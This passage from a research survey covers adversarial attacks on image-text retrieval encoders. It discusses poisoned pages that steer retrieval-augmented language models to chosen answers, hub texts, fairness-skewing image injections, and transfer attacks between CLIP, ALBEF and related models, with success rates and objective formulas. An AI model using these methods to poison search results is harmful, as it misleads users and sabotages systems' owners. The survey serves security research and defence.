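The researchers took 100 pages that ranked near the bottom of a collection of 1.2 million for the test questions. They optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 new ones. On average, a single altered page ranked in the top ten for 41.9% of the new questions with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. It ranked first for 11.8% with DSE and 10.3% with ColPali.

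These figures come from an attack that could change any pixel on the page by any amount, and it left visible damage. Another version shrank the page and changed only a wide margin around it. The page still reached the top ten for 40.0% of questions with DSE, but for only 9.9% with ColPali. Confining the noise to the margin makes the attack practical for a seller who needs customers to read the page, although they would see the noise in a margin this wide.

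Attacks were much more successful when they targeted a small group of similar questions that the attacker knew in advance. With ten groups of ten questions, each of the 3,000 altered pages ranked first for all ten questions in its group. On the one page tested, a margin of about 3% was enough to put the page in the top five for every known question. ColPali was slightly easier to attack than the other encoder in this setting, although it was harder to attack with a page meant for all questions.

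Pages optimised for Wikipedia questions sometimes also worked when planted among quite different documents. With DSE, a single page reached the top five for 69.2% of questions in one ViDoRe dataset and 52.8% in another, but for 1% or less in two others, one of them in French. The high figures cannot be compared directly with the Wikipedia results, because ViDoRe's galleries are much smaller, so a planted page has fewer competitors.

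*One Pic is All it Takes* set a harder task. Within a perturbation budget of 8/255, the altered page had to rank highly and also make a language model that reads images give a chosen answer. The following results are for a ViDoRe dataset with 1,000 pages and 100 questions, and the ranges cover three language models.

| Encoder | One known question: page first | Five related questions: page first | Any question: page first | Any question: page in top five |
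|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large version | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% | 13–19% |

For the "any question" columns, the researchers built the page using 80 questions and tested it on the other 20. The figures for one question come from only five starting pages, so 60% means three successes. On a second dataset, attacks on a single question succeeded every time with all three encoders. A page meant for any question again worked well only on CLIP, where it ranked first for 71% to 73% of questions, compared with at most 5% for the other two encoders.

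The researchers attribute the difference to the modality gap. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, CLIP's questions form a separate cluster, which gives an attacker one region to move a page toward, while ColPali's and GME's questions are mixed in with the pages. These maps are only suggestive because they distort distances. ColPali's scoring also plays a part. When the researchers replaced its best-match rule with an average over all matches, the share of questions for which the attack page ranked first rose from zero to 25%. But GME, which produces a single embedding per page and so doesn't use that rule, was also resistant.

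Competition from real pages is another possible explanation. CLIP was not made for documents and ranked a correct page first for only 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. A planted page can more easily outrank correct pages when they score poorly. The attack also had to use part of its small allowed perturbation to steer the language model. ColPali's resistance was limited even so, since the pixel-poisoning attack, with no perturbation limit and no second goal, reached first place for one Wikipedia question in ten.

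Without access to the encoder, pages meant to match any question failed completely. Building the page on several encoders helped only if the attacked one was among them, and even then the page ranked first for 7% of questions on CLIP and none on the others. To target a single question without using gradients, the researchers asked the image generator in Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a picture that the system would retrieve. The results ranked first in every case on CLIP and GME and in 60% of cases on ColPali. Many of these pictures contained relevant text, which the encoders can read. This is closer to search-engine spam than to an adversarial perturbation, and making the encoder robust to pixel changes would not prevent it.

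Rephrasing the questions before searching barely affected attacks on CLIP that used pages aimed at all questions, but it reduced the success rate of single-question attacks on ColPali from as much as 60% to 20%.

### One request in many wordings

People often ask for the same thing in different words, a case that falls between a single query and a whole topic. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2026) built an attack for this case, called Collisio, in *Poison once, fool many*. Collisio generates alternative wordings of a known query and adjusts a picture to maximise the sum of its similarities with all of them. With cosine similarity, this amounts to moving the picture's embedding toward the average of the wordings' embeddings, so the optimisation is the same as for a hub.

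The experiments used one human caption of a COCO or Flickr30K image as the known query and its other captions as the searches. They covered two versions of CLIP, as well as BLIP-2, a newer image-text model. On CLIP's Vision Transformer, with a budget of 4/255 on Flickr30K, an image aimed only at the known caption ranked first for that caption in 100% of cases and for the unseen captions in 89.2%. CLIP is so easy to attack that the exact wording made little difference. On BLIP-2, the figures were 85.2% and 31.0%.

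The alternative wordings helped only modestly. On CLIP, the best version raised success with unseen captions from 89.2% to 94.0%. It used captions of the five pictures that the system returned for the known query, so the attacker must be able to search the system. On BLIP-2, the best result was 38.6%. Alternatives did not help in every case, although Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues write that they always do. Using 15 captions of the single top picture lowered success on BLIP-2 to 24.3%, perhaps because those captions described details of the picture that other people's captions left out. Synonyms made almost no difference.

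BLIP-2 also finds the right picture far more often than CLIP (85.1% against 61.2% on Flickr30K), which again suggests that a planted picture is less likely to succeed when it competes with strong matches. A larger perturbation budget narrows the difference. At 8/255, success on BLIP-2 with unseen captions was 49.0% even without alternative wordings, and the best set of alternatives added about 12 points. JPEG compression and adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP substantially reduced the attack's success but also lowered ordinary accuracy to some extent.

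An image added by an attacker can do harm even when it fits the query. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) describes FairLess, an attack that adds a few altered images to a gallery to change which people appear in the results. A search for the head of a large company might return only men, all of whom could plausibly be executives. Users would have little reason to suspect tampering, since each result looks correct on its own.

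The researchers tested FairLess on COCO pictures labelled for gender and race, using two versions of CLIP, BLIP-2 and two CLIP variants that other researchers had trained to reduce bias. Results were unequal before the attack, partly because of the encoders and partly because of who appeared in the gallery. FairLess created or increased disparities even in the less biased variants. These variants aim to remove biases learned in training, but an attacker with full access can optimise pictures against the corrected embeddings. JPEG compression weakened FairLess but did not remove the disparities, some of which the attack had not caused.

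### One text that matches many images

A text can also be a hub. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for a single text that an encoder places close to as many images as possible. The ideal embedding is easy to calculate because it is the average of the image embeddings, but finding a text with that embedding is hard.

They solved this in three steps. First they averaged the embeddings of COCO's validation images. Then they trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, gave it the average embedding, and kept the best of the 4,096 texts it produced. Finally they replaced one token at a time with whichever alternative most raised the average similarity, tracking several candidate texts at once. For one version of CLIP, the last step took about three and a half hours on eight graphics cards. The method needs the embeddings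 but no gradients.

The resulting texts are mostly nonsense, such as "photo taken using dnskarchivesdgs unparalleled". Several contain "photo" or "photographer", and Deguchi and colleagues suggest that such words were common in the training captions. The search moved the text's embedding out of the text cluster and toward the centre of the images, the reverse of what happens when an image becomes a hub for text queries.

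They measured the effect with CLIPScore, which rates how well a caption fits an image by multiplying their cosine similarity by 2.5. On COCO with CLIP ViT-B/32, the single hub text averaged 0.842 and human captions 0.759, which correspond to similarities of about 0.34 and 0.30. The hub text outscored human captions on average for all ten encoders tested. On nocaps, a collection with less familiar objects, it did so for only five, so part of the advantage depends on the kind of images used in the search. Using CLIPScore to compare captioning systems could still reward gibberish.

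The damage to image-to-text retrieval varied widely across the five encoders tested. Adding one hub text to COCO's 25,000 captions reduced the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 50.5% to 44.2% on CLIP ViT-B/32. On the best retriever, a large encoder from Apple, the share fell from 70.4% to 41.1%. Adding a random caption instead had no effect. The losses are smaller than the CLIPScore results might suggest because a hub text has to outrank every other caption, including all five correct ones for the image.

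Deguchi and colleagues also added 1,000 copies of each hub text. With the Apple encoder, the share of correct captions that appeared in the first 1,000 results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%, because the copies took nearly all the places wherever the hub text outranked the correct captions. Removing duplicates would prevent this, but a single copy could still take first place. A language model could flag the nonsensical texts, but Deguchi and colleagues warn that running it on every item would take a lot of computation and might also remove legitimate texts full of technical terms or new words.

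## Experiments that carry attacks from one model to another

The newest attacks built on a surrogate model usually fool separately trained image-text models, if any wrong match counts as a success. Attacks built on a public pre-trained encoder can also work on fine-tuned versions of it, but results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure.

### Changing pictures and captions together

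Most transfer attacks on retrieval alter both the image and the caption. Zhang, Yi and Sang designed an early example, Co-Attack, for white-box use. They observed that separate attacks on an image and its caption can work against each other, for instance if both embeddings move in the same direction and stay close together. On CLIP, Co-Attack therefore moves the altered image's embedding away from the altered caption's. On fused models such as ALBEF, it moves the joint embedding of image and caption away from the original one.

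Lu and colleagues then tested whether such attacks transfer between models. Co-Attack was much weaker on any model other than the surrogate, even between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same architecture. This was partly because each image has several correct captions. Co-Attack pushes an image away from one of them, but in another model the image may still match one of the others. On TCL, this happened with 50.5% of the images that had fooled ALBEF.

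Their own method, the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), uses a picture's whole set of captions in three steps:

1. Change a word in each caption so that its embedding moves away from the original picture.
2. Change the picture so that copies of it at several sizes all move away from all the altered captions.
3. Choose the caption changes again, this time to move the captions away from the altered picture.

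With SGA, using other correct captions made the attack fail on TCL for only 28.9% of the pictures that had fooled ALBEF. The improvement was smaller on CLIP, where this share fell from 41% to 35% for the Vision Transformer and from 43% to 39% for the ResNet.

### Using many views of a picture

Later attacks are designed to avoid perturbations that depend on the details of one model. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) enlarge the picture, slide a cropping window across it, and push the features of every crop away from those of the original picture, in the early and middle layers as well as in the final embedding. They reason that models differ less in how they process fine detail than in how they match pictures to sentences.

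The enlarged crops contribute most of the gain. The full attack had an image-to-text success rate of 32.5% when transferred from a CLIP Vision Transformer to ALBEF at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The rate fell to 12.6% without the enlarged crops and to 27.6% without the objective that covers several layers.

Li, Xu and colleagues combine several views with attraction toward wrong captions. Their attack, SADCA, alternates five times between changing the captions and changing the picture. In simplified form, the picture's part of the attack minimises

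$$\sum_{m}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_m)\big)-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{20}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(n_k)\big),$$

where the $t_m$ are the picture's own captions, the $n_k$ are 20 random captions of other pictures, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first sum drives the picture away from its correct captions and the second draws it toward wrong ones. Random crops, rotations and changes in brightness make the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions. SADCA took 4.4 hours on one graphics card for Flickr30K, or about 16 seconds per test picture, while SGA took 50 minutes.

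SADCA uses wrong captions as a guide, but it is an untargeted attack because it does not require the model to retrieve any particular caption. Co-Attack, SGA and MAA are also untargeted.

### Success between separately trained models

The table compares SADCA with a second recent attack, *Transform to Transfer* (2026). Both used a budget of 8/255 and changed one word per caption. The figures are image-to-text success rates at rank 1. "CLIP ViT" uses a Vision Transformer, and "CLIP ResNet" uses a ResNet-101.

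| Surrogate | Attacked model | SADCA, Flickr30K | Transform to Transfer, Flickr30K | Transform to Transfer, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | 81.1% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ResNet | 85.4% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet | 97.9% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | 87.1% | 81.0% | 91.8% |
| CLIP ResNet | CLIP ViT | 77.2% | 80.7% | 92.2% |
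| CLIP ResNet | ALBEF | 49.4% | 55.2% | 75.6% |

Neither attack is stronger for every pair. Both do worst from CLIP ResNet to ALBEF, so the choice of surrogate still matters.

Transfer attacks have improved quickly. At the same budget, adversarial examples crafted on ALBEF fooled CLIP ViT in 36.7% of cases with the older SGA attack and in 92.3% with *Transform to Transfer*. The lower figure therefore reflected the limits of SGA more than any robustness in CLIP, and a failed transfer today is equally weak evidence that a model is safe.

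The newer attacks also do more damage further down the results. When attacks made on ALBEF were tested on CLIP ViT, SADCA pushed every correct caption out of the top ten in 55.1% of cases and *Transform to Transfer* did so in 78.7%. From CLIP ResNet to ALBEF, the rates were 20.9% and 26.7%, so most pictures still had a correct caption in the top ten.

### How much the changed word contributes

These high rates reflect changes to the captions as well as the weakness of the image encoder. Zhang, Bai and Huang ran several attacks with and without the caption changes. SGA attacks transferred from CLIP's Vision Transformer to ALBEF succeeded in 5.1% of cases when they altered only the picture and 14.9% when they altered the caption too. Changing one word in each caption and leaving the picture unchanged succeeded in 9.2%.

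The changed word can also make a caption false. For example, *Transform to Transfer* replaces "house" with "capitol" in a caption about men sitting on the roof of a house, and "igloo" with "octagon" in a caption about people standing in front of an igloo. An encoder that stops matching the igloo photograph to the "octagon" caption is correct, yet the benchmark can count the lost match as a successful attack.

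This problem also affects SADCA's results on commercial assistants. Li, Xu and colleagues showed altered pictures to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and asked whether each picture matched its altered caption. They apparently counted every "no" as a success, although some of those answers must have been right. The success rates were 78.6% for GPT-5 and 79.0% for Claude 4.5, compared with 23.9% and 21.8% for unaltered inputs.

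Captioning gives a cleaner test because the attacked model receives only a picture. Li, Xu and colleagues used ALBEF to create altered pictures, then gave them to BLIP to caption. BLIP's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 133.3 to 50.3, so the altered pictures transfer at least between these two models.

The choice of surrogate matters in this test too. At half that budget, Zhang, Bai and Huang lowered BLIP's score to 84.0 with pictures made using ALBEF, but only to 107.5 with pictures made using CLIP's Vision Transformer. ALBEF and BLIP have several designers in common and similar structures, so they are more closely related than CLIP and BLIP.

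### What ALBEF and TCL have in common

Attacks built on ALBEF almost always work on TCL, but this may not be due to shared pre-training alone, because the two models also have similar architectures. Their image encoders are the same type of 12-layer Vision Transformer, and their text and multimodal encoders have six layers each. In pre-training, both use a contrastive loss, to which TCL adds an image-to-image loss. Their pre-training data also overlap, since both models learned from public collections that include COCO.

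The model families also differ in input size: ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels, while the CLIP models in these tests take 224 by 224. Zhang, Bai and Huang resized altered images whenever they moved them from one family to the other, which can weaken a finely tuned pattern. Some of the advantage of attacking a model in the same family may therefore come from avoiding this resizing rather than from what the models learned.

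Comparing different surrogates on the same attacked model gives a clearer picture, because some models are easier to fool than others. The next table does this for plain PGD, which changes only the picture. It shows the image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K that Li, Xu and colleagues report at rank 1:

| Attacked model | Built on ALBEF | Built on TCL | Built on CLIP ViT | Built on CLIP ResNet |
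|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | – | 35.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| TCL | 24.0% | – | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| CLIP ViT | 10.7% | 10.2% | – | 5.4% |
| CLIP ResNet | 14.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | – |

ALBEF and TCL are each far more vulnerable to adversarial images crafted against the other than to those crafted against CLIP. The two CLIP models, CLIP ViT and CLIP ResNet, do not show this pattern, although they were trained on the same data with the same loss. Images crafted against ALBEF or TCL fooled CLIP ViT about twice as often as images crafted against CLIP ResNet.

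That result is only weak evidence that architecture matters more than training data, even though ALBEF, TCL and CLIP ViT all use the same type of image network. CLIP ResNet differs from ALBEF in both architecture and training data, yet it was just as vulnerable to pictures built on ALBEF. The pictures built on CLIP ViT were also weaker from the start, since PGD succeeded less often on CLIP ViT itself (69%) than on ALBEF (94%).

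Stronger attacks give a different ranking. With SADCA, images built on CLIP ViT fooled CLIP ResNet in 97.9% of cases, more often than those built on ALBEF (85.4%) or TCL (86.5%). Images built on CLIP ResNet fooled CLIP ViT in 77.2% of cases, slightly less often than those built on ALBEF (81.1%) or TCL (78.3%). Shared training data and a shared loss seem to help attacks transfer from CLIP ViT to CLIP ResNet, but not from CLIP ResNet to CLIP ViT.

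The advantage of attacking a model related to the source also depends on details of the attack. Li, Xu and colleagues replaced SADCA's random views with transformations from SIA, an older method for attacking classifiers. The success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL rose slightly to 99.6%, but the rate from ALBEF to CLIP ViT fell from 81.1% to 70.6%, widening the gap between them from 17 to 29 percentage points.

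Zhang, Bai and Huang conclude that attacks transfer better between models with similar objectives, training schemes "and/or architectures". The experiments here do not show which of these similarities helps, because ALBEF and TCL share all three and no experiment varies them one at a time.

### Reusing a public encoder unchanged

When a product trains only a small component on top of a public encoder, an attacker can target the encoder without knowing what the product does. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for this situation that produces a universal adversarial patch, a single small image that works when pasted onto almost any picture. The patch covers about 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner.

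A generator network produces the patch. It is trained mainly to move each patched image away from both its original embedding and its caption, and to scramble the relationships between images so that former neighbours in the embedding space are no longer close. Zhou and colleagues trained the patch on one dataset and tested it on retrieval components that they had trained on other datasets, with CLIP's own weights frozen.

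The measure of success was the fall in mean average precision, a score that is higher when relevant items rank nearer the top. With a patch trained on the NUS-WIDE dataset, the average fall on four datasets ranged from 59 to 72 percentage points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 20 to 48 points for CLIP ResNet-101. All the models came from the same pre-training programme, so the architecture, or something that varies with it, can make a large difference to the patch's effect.

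Adversarial training of the component on top didn't help. On the Pascal-Sentence dataset, the patch still lowered the score for CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 76 points. This makes sense because the component receives only the displaced embedding and can't recover information that the encoder has already lost.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reached similar results with a separate perturbation for each picture. The attack uses PGD to push a picture's features away from their original position, after subtracting the average features of many pictures. The subtraction corrects for the cone effect, which would otherwise make cosine similarities uninformative for some encoders.

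The attack doesn't use any information about the task. With a typical change of about 2.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on a 1,000-class test from 56% to 0.03%. In searches for photographs of the same building, it lowered mean average precision on the easiest queries from 82.1% to 0.6% for the smallest version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. For the largest version, precision fell from 85.2% to 7.4%.

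All these systems used the attacked encoder unchanged, so the results show how widely one weakness can spread, but not whether it survives fine-tuning.

### Why early layers can carry a weakness forward

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) compared the weights of three networks before and after fine-tuning and found that later layers changed more than early ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in nearly all photographs. Later layers combine these into features that depend more on the task, such as the headlamps and tyres that help distinguish car models.

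Ban and Dong therefore attack the first layer. They look for one perturbation that makes its outputs as large as possible on average:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f^{(1)}(x+\delta)\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05,$$

where $f^{(1)}(x)$ is the first layer's output. The limit is equivalent to about 13/255. Since the same $\delta$ goes onto every picture, this is a universal perturbation. The large outputs drown out the useful signal before it reaches the later layers, so changing those layers doesn't necessarily restore it.

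Datasets differ in typical brightness and contrast, so the researchers optimised the perturbation on random noise images with varying averages and spreads as well as on ImageNet pictures. For ResNet-101, this raised the attack's average success rate on fine-tuned models from 67% to 72%.

They tested the final perturbations on ten classification tasks, with a separate fine-tuned model for each. The average error rates were 72% for ResNet-101 (compared with 59% for the best earlier universal perturbations), 78% for ResNet-50 (compared with 69%) and 95% for a Vision Transformer (compared with 78%). These figures include pictures that the models would have misclassified anyway. Success also varied widely between tasks, from 11% to 95% for ResNet-101.

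The strongest evidence for the role of early layers is that fine-tuning reversed the ranking of two attacks. Before fine-tuning, the best earlier method fooled ResNet-101 on ImageNet 95% of the time, and the basic first-layer attack fooled it 37% of the time. After fine-tuning, their average rates were 59% and 67%, respectively. An attack that exploits the later layers is stronger at first but loses more when those layers change.

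Ban and Dong's explanation is that the first-layer attack depends less on the particular picture. They found that the attack's gradients for different pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the first-layer attack and less than 0.001 with the earlier method. If the same change works on nearly every picture, a perturbation made on one dataset should also work on another.

Zhou and colleagues had much less success with this method, which lowered retrieval scores by less than 6 points on two versions of CLIP with frozen weights. They suggest that CLIP's enormous training set makes it more robust, but their own patch worked well on the same models. A more likely reason is that a faint pattern made on ImageNet pictures is a weaker attack than a patch that can change its pixels freely and was trained using CLIP's own embeddings.

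### How success falls with fine-tuning

Pulfer and colleagues measured transfer after different amounts of fine-tuning. They altered pictures using three public encoders, then showed them to classifiers made from those encoders. Some classifiers used the encoder unchanged. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, in this case to the attention layers. A third group had all their weights fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes under attack, so low figures mean that the attack worked:

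| Encoder | Encoder unchanged | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks. The pattern was the same for attacks designed for the original classifier's labels, where accuracy was between 76% and 92% after full fine-tuning. This matters because owners often choose LoRA to save money and may assume that their adapted model is safe from attacks on the public one.

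As with AudioCLIP, full fine-tuning made the attacker's copy out of date, but PGD on the new weights could still succeed.

Ban and Dong found that longer fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. They followed one model as it trained on STL10, a small set of labelled photographs. After five passes through the data, its accuracy was 95.4% on ordinary pictures and 55.0% on pictures with the universal perturbation. By the 19th pass, accuracy on ordinary pictures had risen by 1.6 points, but accuracy under attack had dropped to 29.0%.

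The two studies' results differ even for Vision Transformers pre-trained with the same method, MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Ban and Dong's perturbation caused an average error rate of 95% after fine-tuning, while the fully fine-tuned MAE model in Pulfer and colleagues' test still classified 87% of altered pictures correctly.

Several differences could explain this. Ban and Dong attacked the first layer with a larger budget, whereas Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder's final features, which fine-tuning is more likely to change. The fine-tuning data also differed, and ImageNet, with over a million images, can change an encoder more than a small dataset does. An attack's success therefore depends on which layers the fine-tuning changes and which layers the attack exploits, as well as on the amount of fine-tuning.

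Both studies tested classification, and the evidence from image-text models is only indirect. Zhang, Bai and Huang built attacks on the retrieval version of ALBEF and tested them on a version for visual grounding, the task of finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. The grounding model's accuracy was 51.2% without an attack. PGD on the picture alone lowered it only to 49.9%, and changing one word lowered it to 46.0%.

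VLAttack, a 2023 method that disrupts features in successive blocks of the network, lowered accuracy to 42.4% when it used ALBEF as the surrogate and changed both inputs. With CLIP as the surrogate, accuracy fell only to 46.5%, so the related model, ALBEF, worked better. With MAA, however, the two surrogates were about equally effective, lowering accuracy to 41.4% for ALBEF and 41.1% for CLIP. A related surrogate evidently isn't a reliable advantage, even when it and the target are two versions of the same model.

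### Transferring a chosen match

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because they have to move an image's embedding to corresponding places in both models. An untargeted attack only has to move the embedding away from its original position, which might cause an error in both models even if the embedding ends up somewhere different in each.

The label attacks by Zhang, Jha and colleagues almost never transferred between Vision Transformers and ResNets. Plain untargeted PGD is the fairer comparison, and its transfer rates between the two CLIP models were 13% and 5%. SADCA's untargeted rates were 98% and 77% with half the label attacks' budget, but SADCA also changes captions and uses many techniques designed for transfer.

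Hubs, which are closer to a retrieval attack, transferred well only when the surrogates included a model closely related to the attacked encoder. Targeted transfer is therefore possible, but it seems to depend much more on the pair of models. These tests differ too much in their budgets and success conditions to give one figure for the shortfall.

### Shared sensitivity and its possible sources

When an altered image fools two models, both must be sensitive to the same change in its pixels. An untargeted attack shows only this, because the models may make different errors. A targeted attack that succeeds on both models is stronger evidence that they have similar features, since both must associate the same pixel pattern with the same concept.

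Two networks can be vulnerable to the same pattern without sharing weights. If they are trained separately on photographs, both are likely to learn edge detectors in their early layers, so a pattern that overloads one might overload the other. A universal pattern can also exist without any training, since some random networks provably have one. Ban and Dong show that a weakness can persist through fine-tuning, but a network trained from random weights on the same ten tasks might fail under the same pattern.

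Pulfer and colleagues' comparison of 18 image encoders suggests that sharing an architecture and training data isn't enough for attacks to transfer between models. All the encoders except the DINOv2 models were trained on ImageNet, and several had the same architecture but different training objectives. Attacks rarely transferred between them. They transferred more often between encoders of different sizes trained with the same method, but even then they often failed. This suggests that transfer depends on the training objective, but the comparison used plain PGD, and attacks on image-text models also transferred poorly with PGD before researchers developed stronger methods.

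Separating the causes of transfer would require training the same encoder several times, changing only one thing each time: the data, the objective or the random starting weights. Attacks built on an untrained copy would show how much of the transfer comes from the architecture alone.

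## Comparisons of encoders with different training histories

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of pre-training on a retrieval encoder's vulnerability. Researchers have attacked many pre-trained encoders and compared some of them with fine-tuned versions, but they do not seem to have attacked untrained copies or copies trained only on the retrieval data. The closest evidence comes from image classification, captioning and question answering, where encoders trained against attacks throughout pre-training have resisted attacks better than encoders made robust afterwards.

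### The experiment that would isolate pre-training

A clean comparison would vary only the encoders' training history and keep the architecture, retrieval dataset and attack the same. For example, four copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 with different histories could search COCO's test set. The random encoder would stay untrained, and the frozen encoder would keep its pre-trained weights. The COCO-only encoder would train from random weights on COCO's roughly 113,000 training images and their captions. The fine-tuned encoder would get the same COCO training after general pre-training.

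Comparing the COCO-only and fine-tuned encoders is most informative, because they share the last stage of training and differ only in starting weights. Comparing the frozen and fine-tuned encoders would show what fine-tuning changes, and comparing the random and COCO-only encoders would show what a modest amount of training adds to the architecture's own sensitivity.

The attack should be projected gradient descent (PGD) on the image alone, at several perturbation budgets. It should be run separately against each encoder, because an attack built on one encoder and tried on the others would partly measure how similar the encoders are. Each training history also needs several random seeds, since the weights from a single seed could be unusual.

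The encoders would still differ in accuracy. The COCO-only encoder would probably retrieve much worse than the fine-tuned one, so its correct captions would outscore incorrect ones by less, and a smaller shift in the embedding would change the result. A higher attack success rate against it could therefore reflect weak retrieval rather than larger shifts in its embeddings. One remedy is to compare attacks only on queries that all three trained encoders get right by similar margins.

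For a random encoder, the embedding shift should be reported as a fraction of the typical distance between unrelated pictures. Based on Liang and colleagues' measurements, a shift of 0.005 would move a picture halfway to a typical other picture in an untrained ResNet, while the same relative move in CLIP's Vision Transformer would require a shift of about 0.27.

### Retrieval results for each history

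No one seems to have tested these attacks on an encoder with random weights. For encoders trained without large-scale image-text data, the closest evidence is how older models such as VSRN performed against RoCOCO's fixed distractors.

Frozen pre-trained encoders have received by far the most attention. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, compared ordinary CLIP with two versions adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. TeCoA trains on altered images, while their own method, MMCoA, also trains on altered texts. They ran Co-Attack on COCO, changing both pictures and captions, with an image budget of 2/255 and 10 steps. The table gives recall under attack:

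| CLIP version | Image-to-text, first result | Image-to-text, top ten | Text-to-image, first result | Text-to-image, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 3.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| TeCoA | 10.9% | 35.8% | 7.4% | 26.3% |
| MMCoA | 13.2% | 39.1% | 7.4% | 26.6% |

CLIP ViT-B/32, the main version used, ranks a correct caption first for about 50% of ordinary COCO images. Adversarial fine-tuning roughly tripled the number of correct matches that survived the attack, but most were still lost. The retrieval test did not include ordinary fine-tuning, so the results don't show what effect it would have had.

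The same researchers did test ordinary fine-tuning on classification. They trained both of CLIP's networks on each dataset and attacked the images with 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. In each cell, the first figure is for CLIP before fine-tuning and the second is for after. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy that survives |
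|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 88.6% / 97.0% | 9.3% / 63.9% | 11% / 66% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.3% / 85.2% | 4.6% / 6.5% | 7% / 8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 59.5% / 79.0% | 1.9% / 4.6% | 3% / 6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 59.2% / 64.6% | 0.8% / 3.9% | 1% / 6% |

Zhou, Bai and colleagues write that even ordinary fine-tuning significantly improved robustness. This is true for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 nearly all the gain came from higher accuracy on unattacked images. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so fine-tuning can leave wide margins between them. Retrieval from 25,000 captions is probably closer to ImageNet, where the fine-tuned models had almost no robustness.

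Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet raised average accuracy across 15 unfamiliar datasets from 4.6% to 7.2% under a combined image and text attack, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 63.1% to 54.2%. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet made the encoder somewhat less sensitive to pixel changes, whereas adversarial fine-tuning reduced its sensitivity by orders of magnitude.

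For retrieval, the closest comparison of frozen and ordinarily fine-tuned encoders is the RoCOCO test by Vo and colleagues, in which both versions of CLIP lost similar shares of their recall at 1. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning a whole encoder, because they retrained only the last layer of each network and did not optimise the distractors against either version.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the ideal experiment. It fine-tunes CLIP, SigLIP and CoCa (another image-text model) with several methods on the same collection of web images and captions, then attacks retrieval on Flickr30K and COCO. However, all three models start from pre-trained weights, so the design can compare fine-tuning methods but cannot show what pre-training contributed.

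Two studies of image-to-image retrieval add evidence about the training objective. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tests ten image encoders, each pre-trained with a different objective. When the attacker and the search system both used CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate was above 99% for every encoder. When the system searched animal photographs instead, the rate ranged from 33.5% to 100%. The type of objective doesn't explain the spread, since SimCLR and NNCLR are both contrastive methods but had rates of almost 100% and 50%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP lost little retrieval quality at 4/255, while competing similarity models such as DreamSim degraded significantly.

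### When a failed attack proves little

If someone ran the four-way experiment and the random encoder resisted an untargeted attack, this would not show that the encoder was robust, because recall at chance level can barely fall. Trained models that perform poorly can also seem more robust than they are. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, to make it produce exact sentences chosen by the attacker. At 4/255, the attack failed every time against versions built on TeCoA, on FARE (another method of adversarial fine-tuning) and on their own robust encoder. But these versions differed greatly in usefulness, with average CIDEr scores of 65, 80 and 121 for their captions of the attacked pictures. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 27% of attempts on the TeCoA version and 65% on the FARE version.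 Wang and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA version seemed safer partly because its output depended less on the picture, which gave an attacker less control over it.

A targeted attack on an untrained dual encoder may fail to move an image's embedding close to a caption's because the image and text cones are far apart, not because the image encoder is stable. Another picture's embedding is a fairer target, because the image encoder can produce it and it is equally well defined for all four training histories.

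Gradients can also fail for numerical reasons. Many programs save time by using half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Half-precision numbers just below 1 are spaced about 0.0005 apart. If an untrained network gives nearly all pictures a similarity of 0.99 with one another, rounding can erase the small differences the attack needs to follow.

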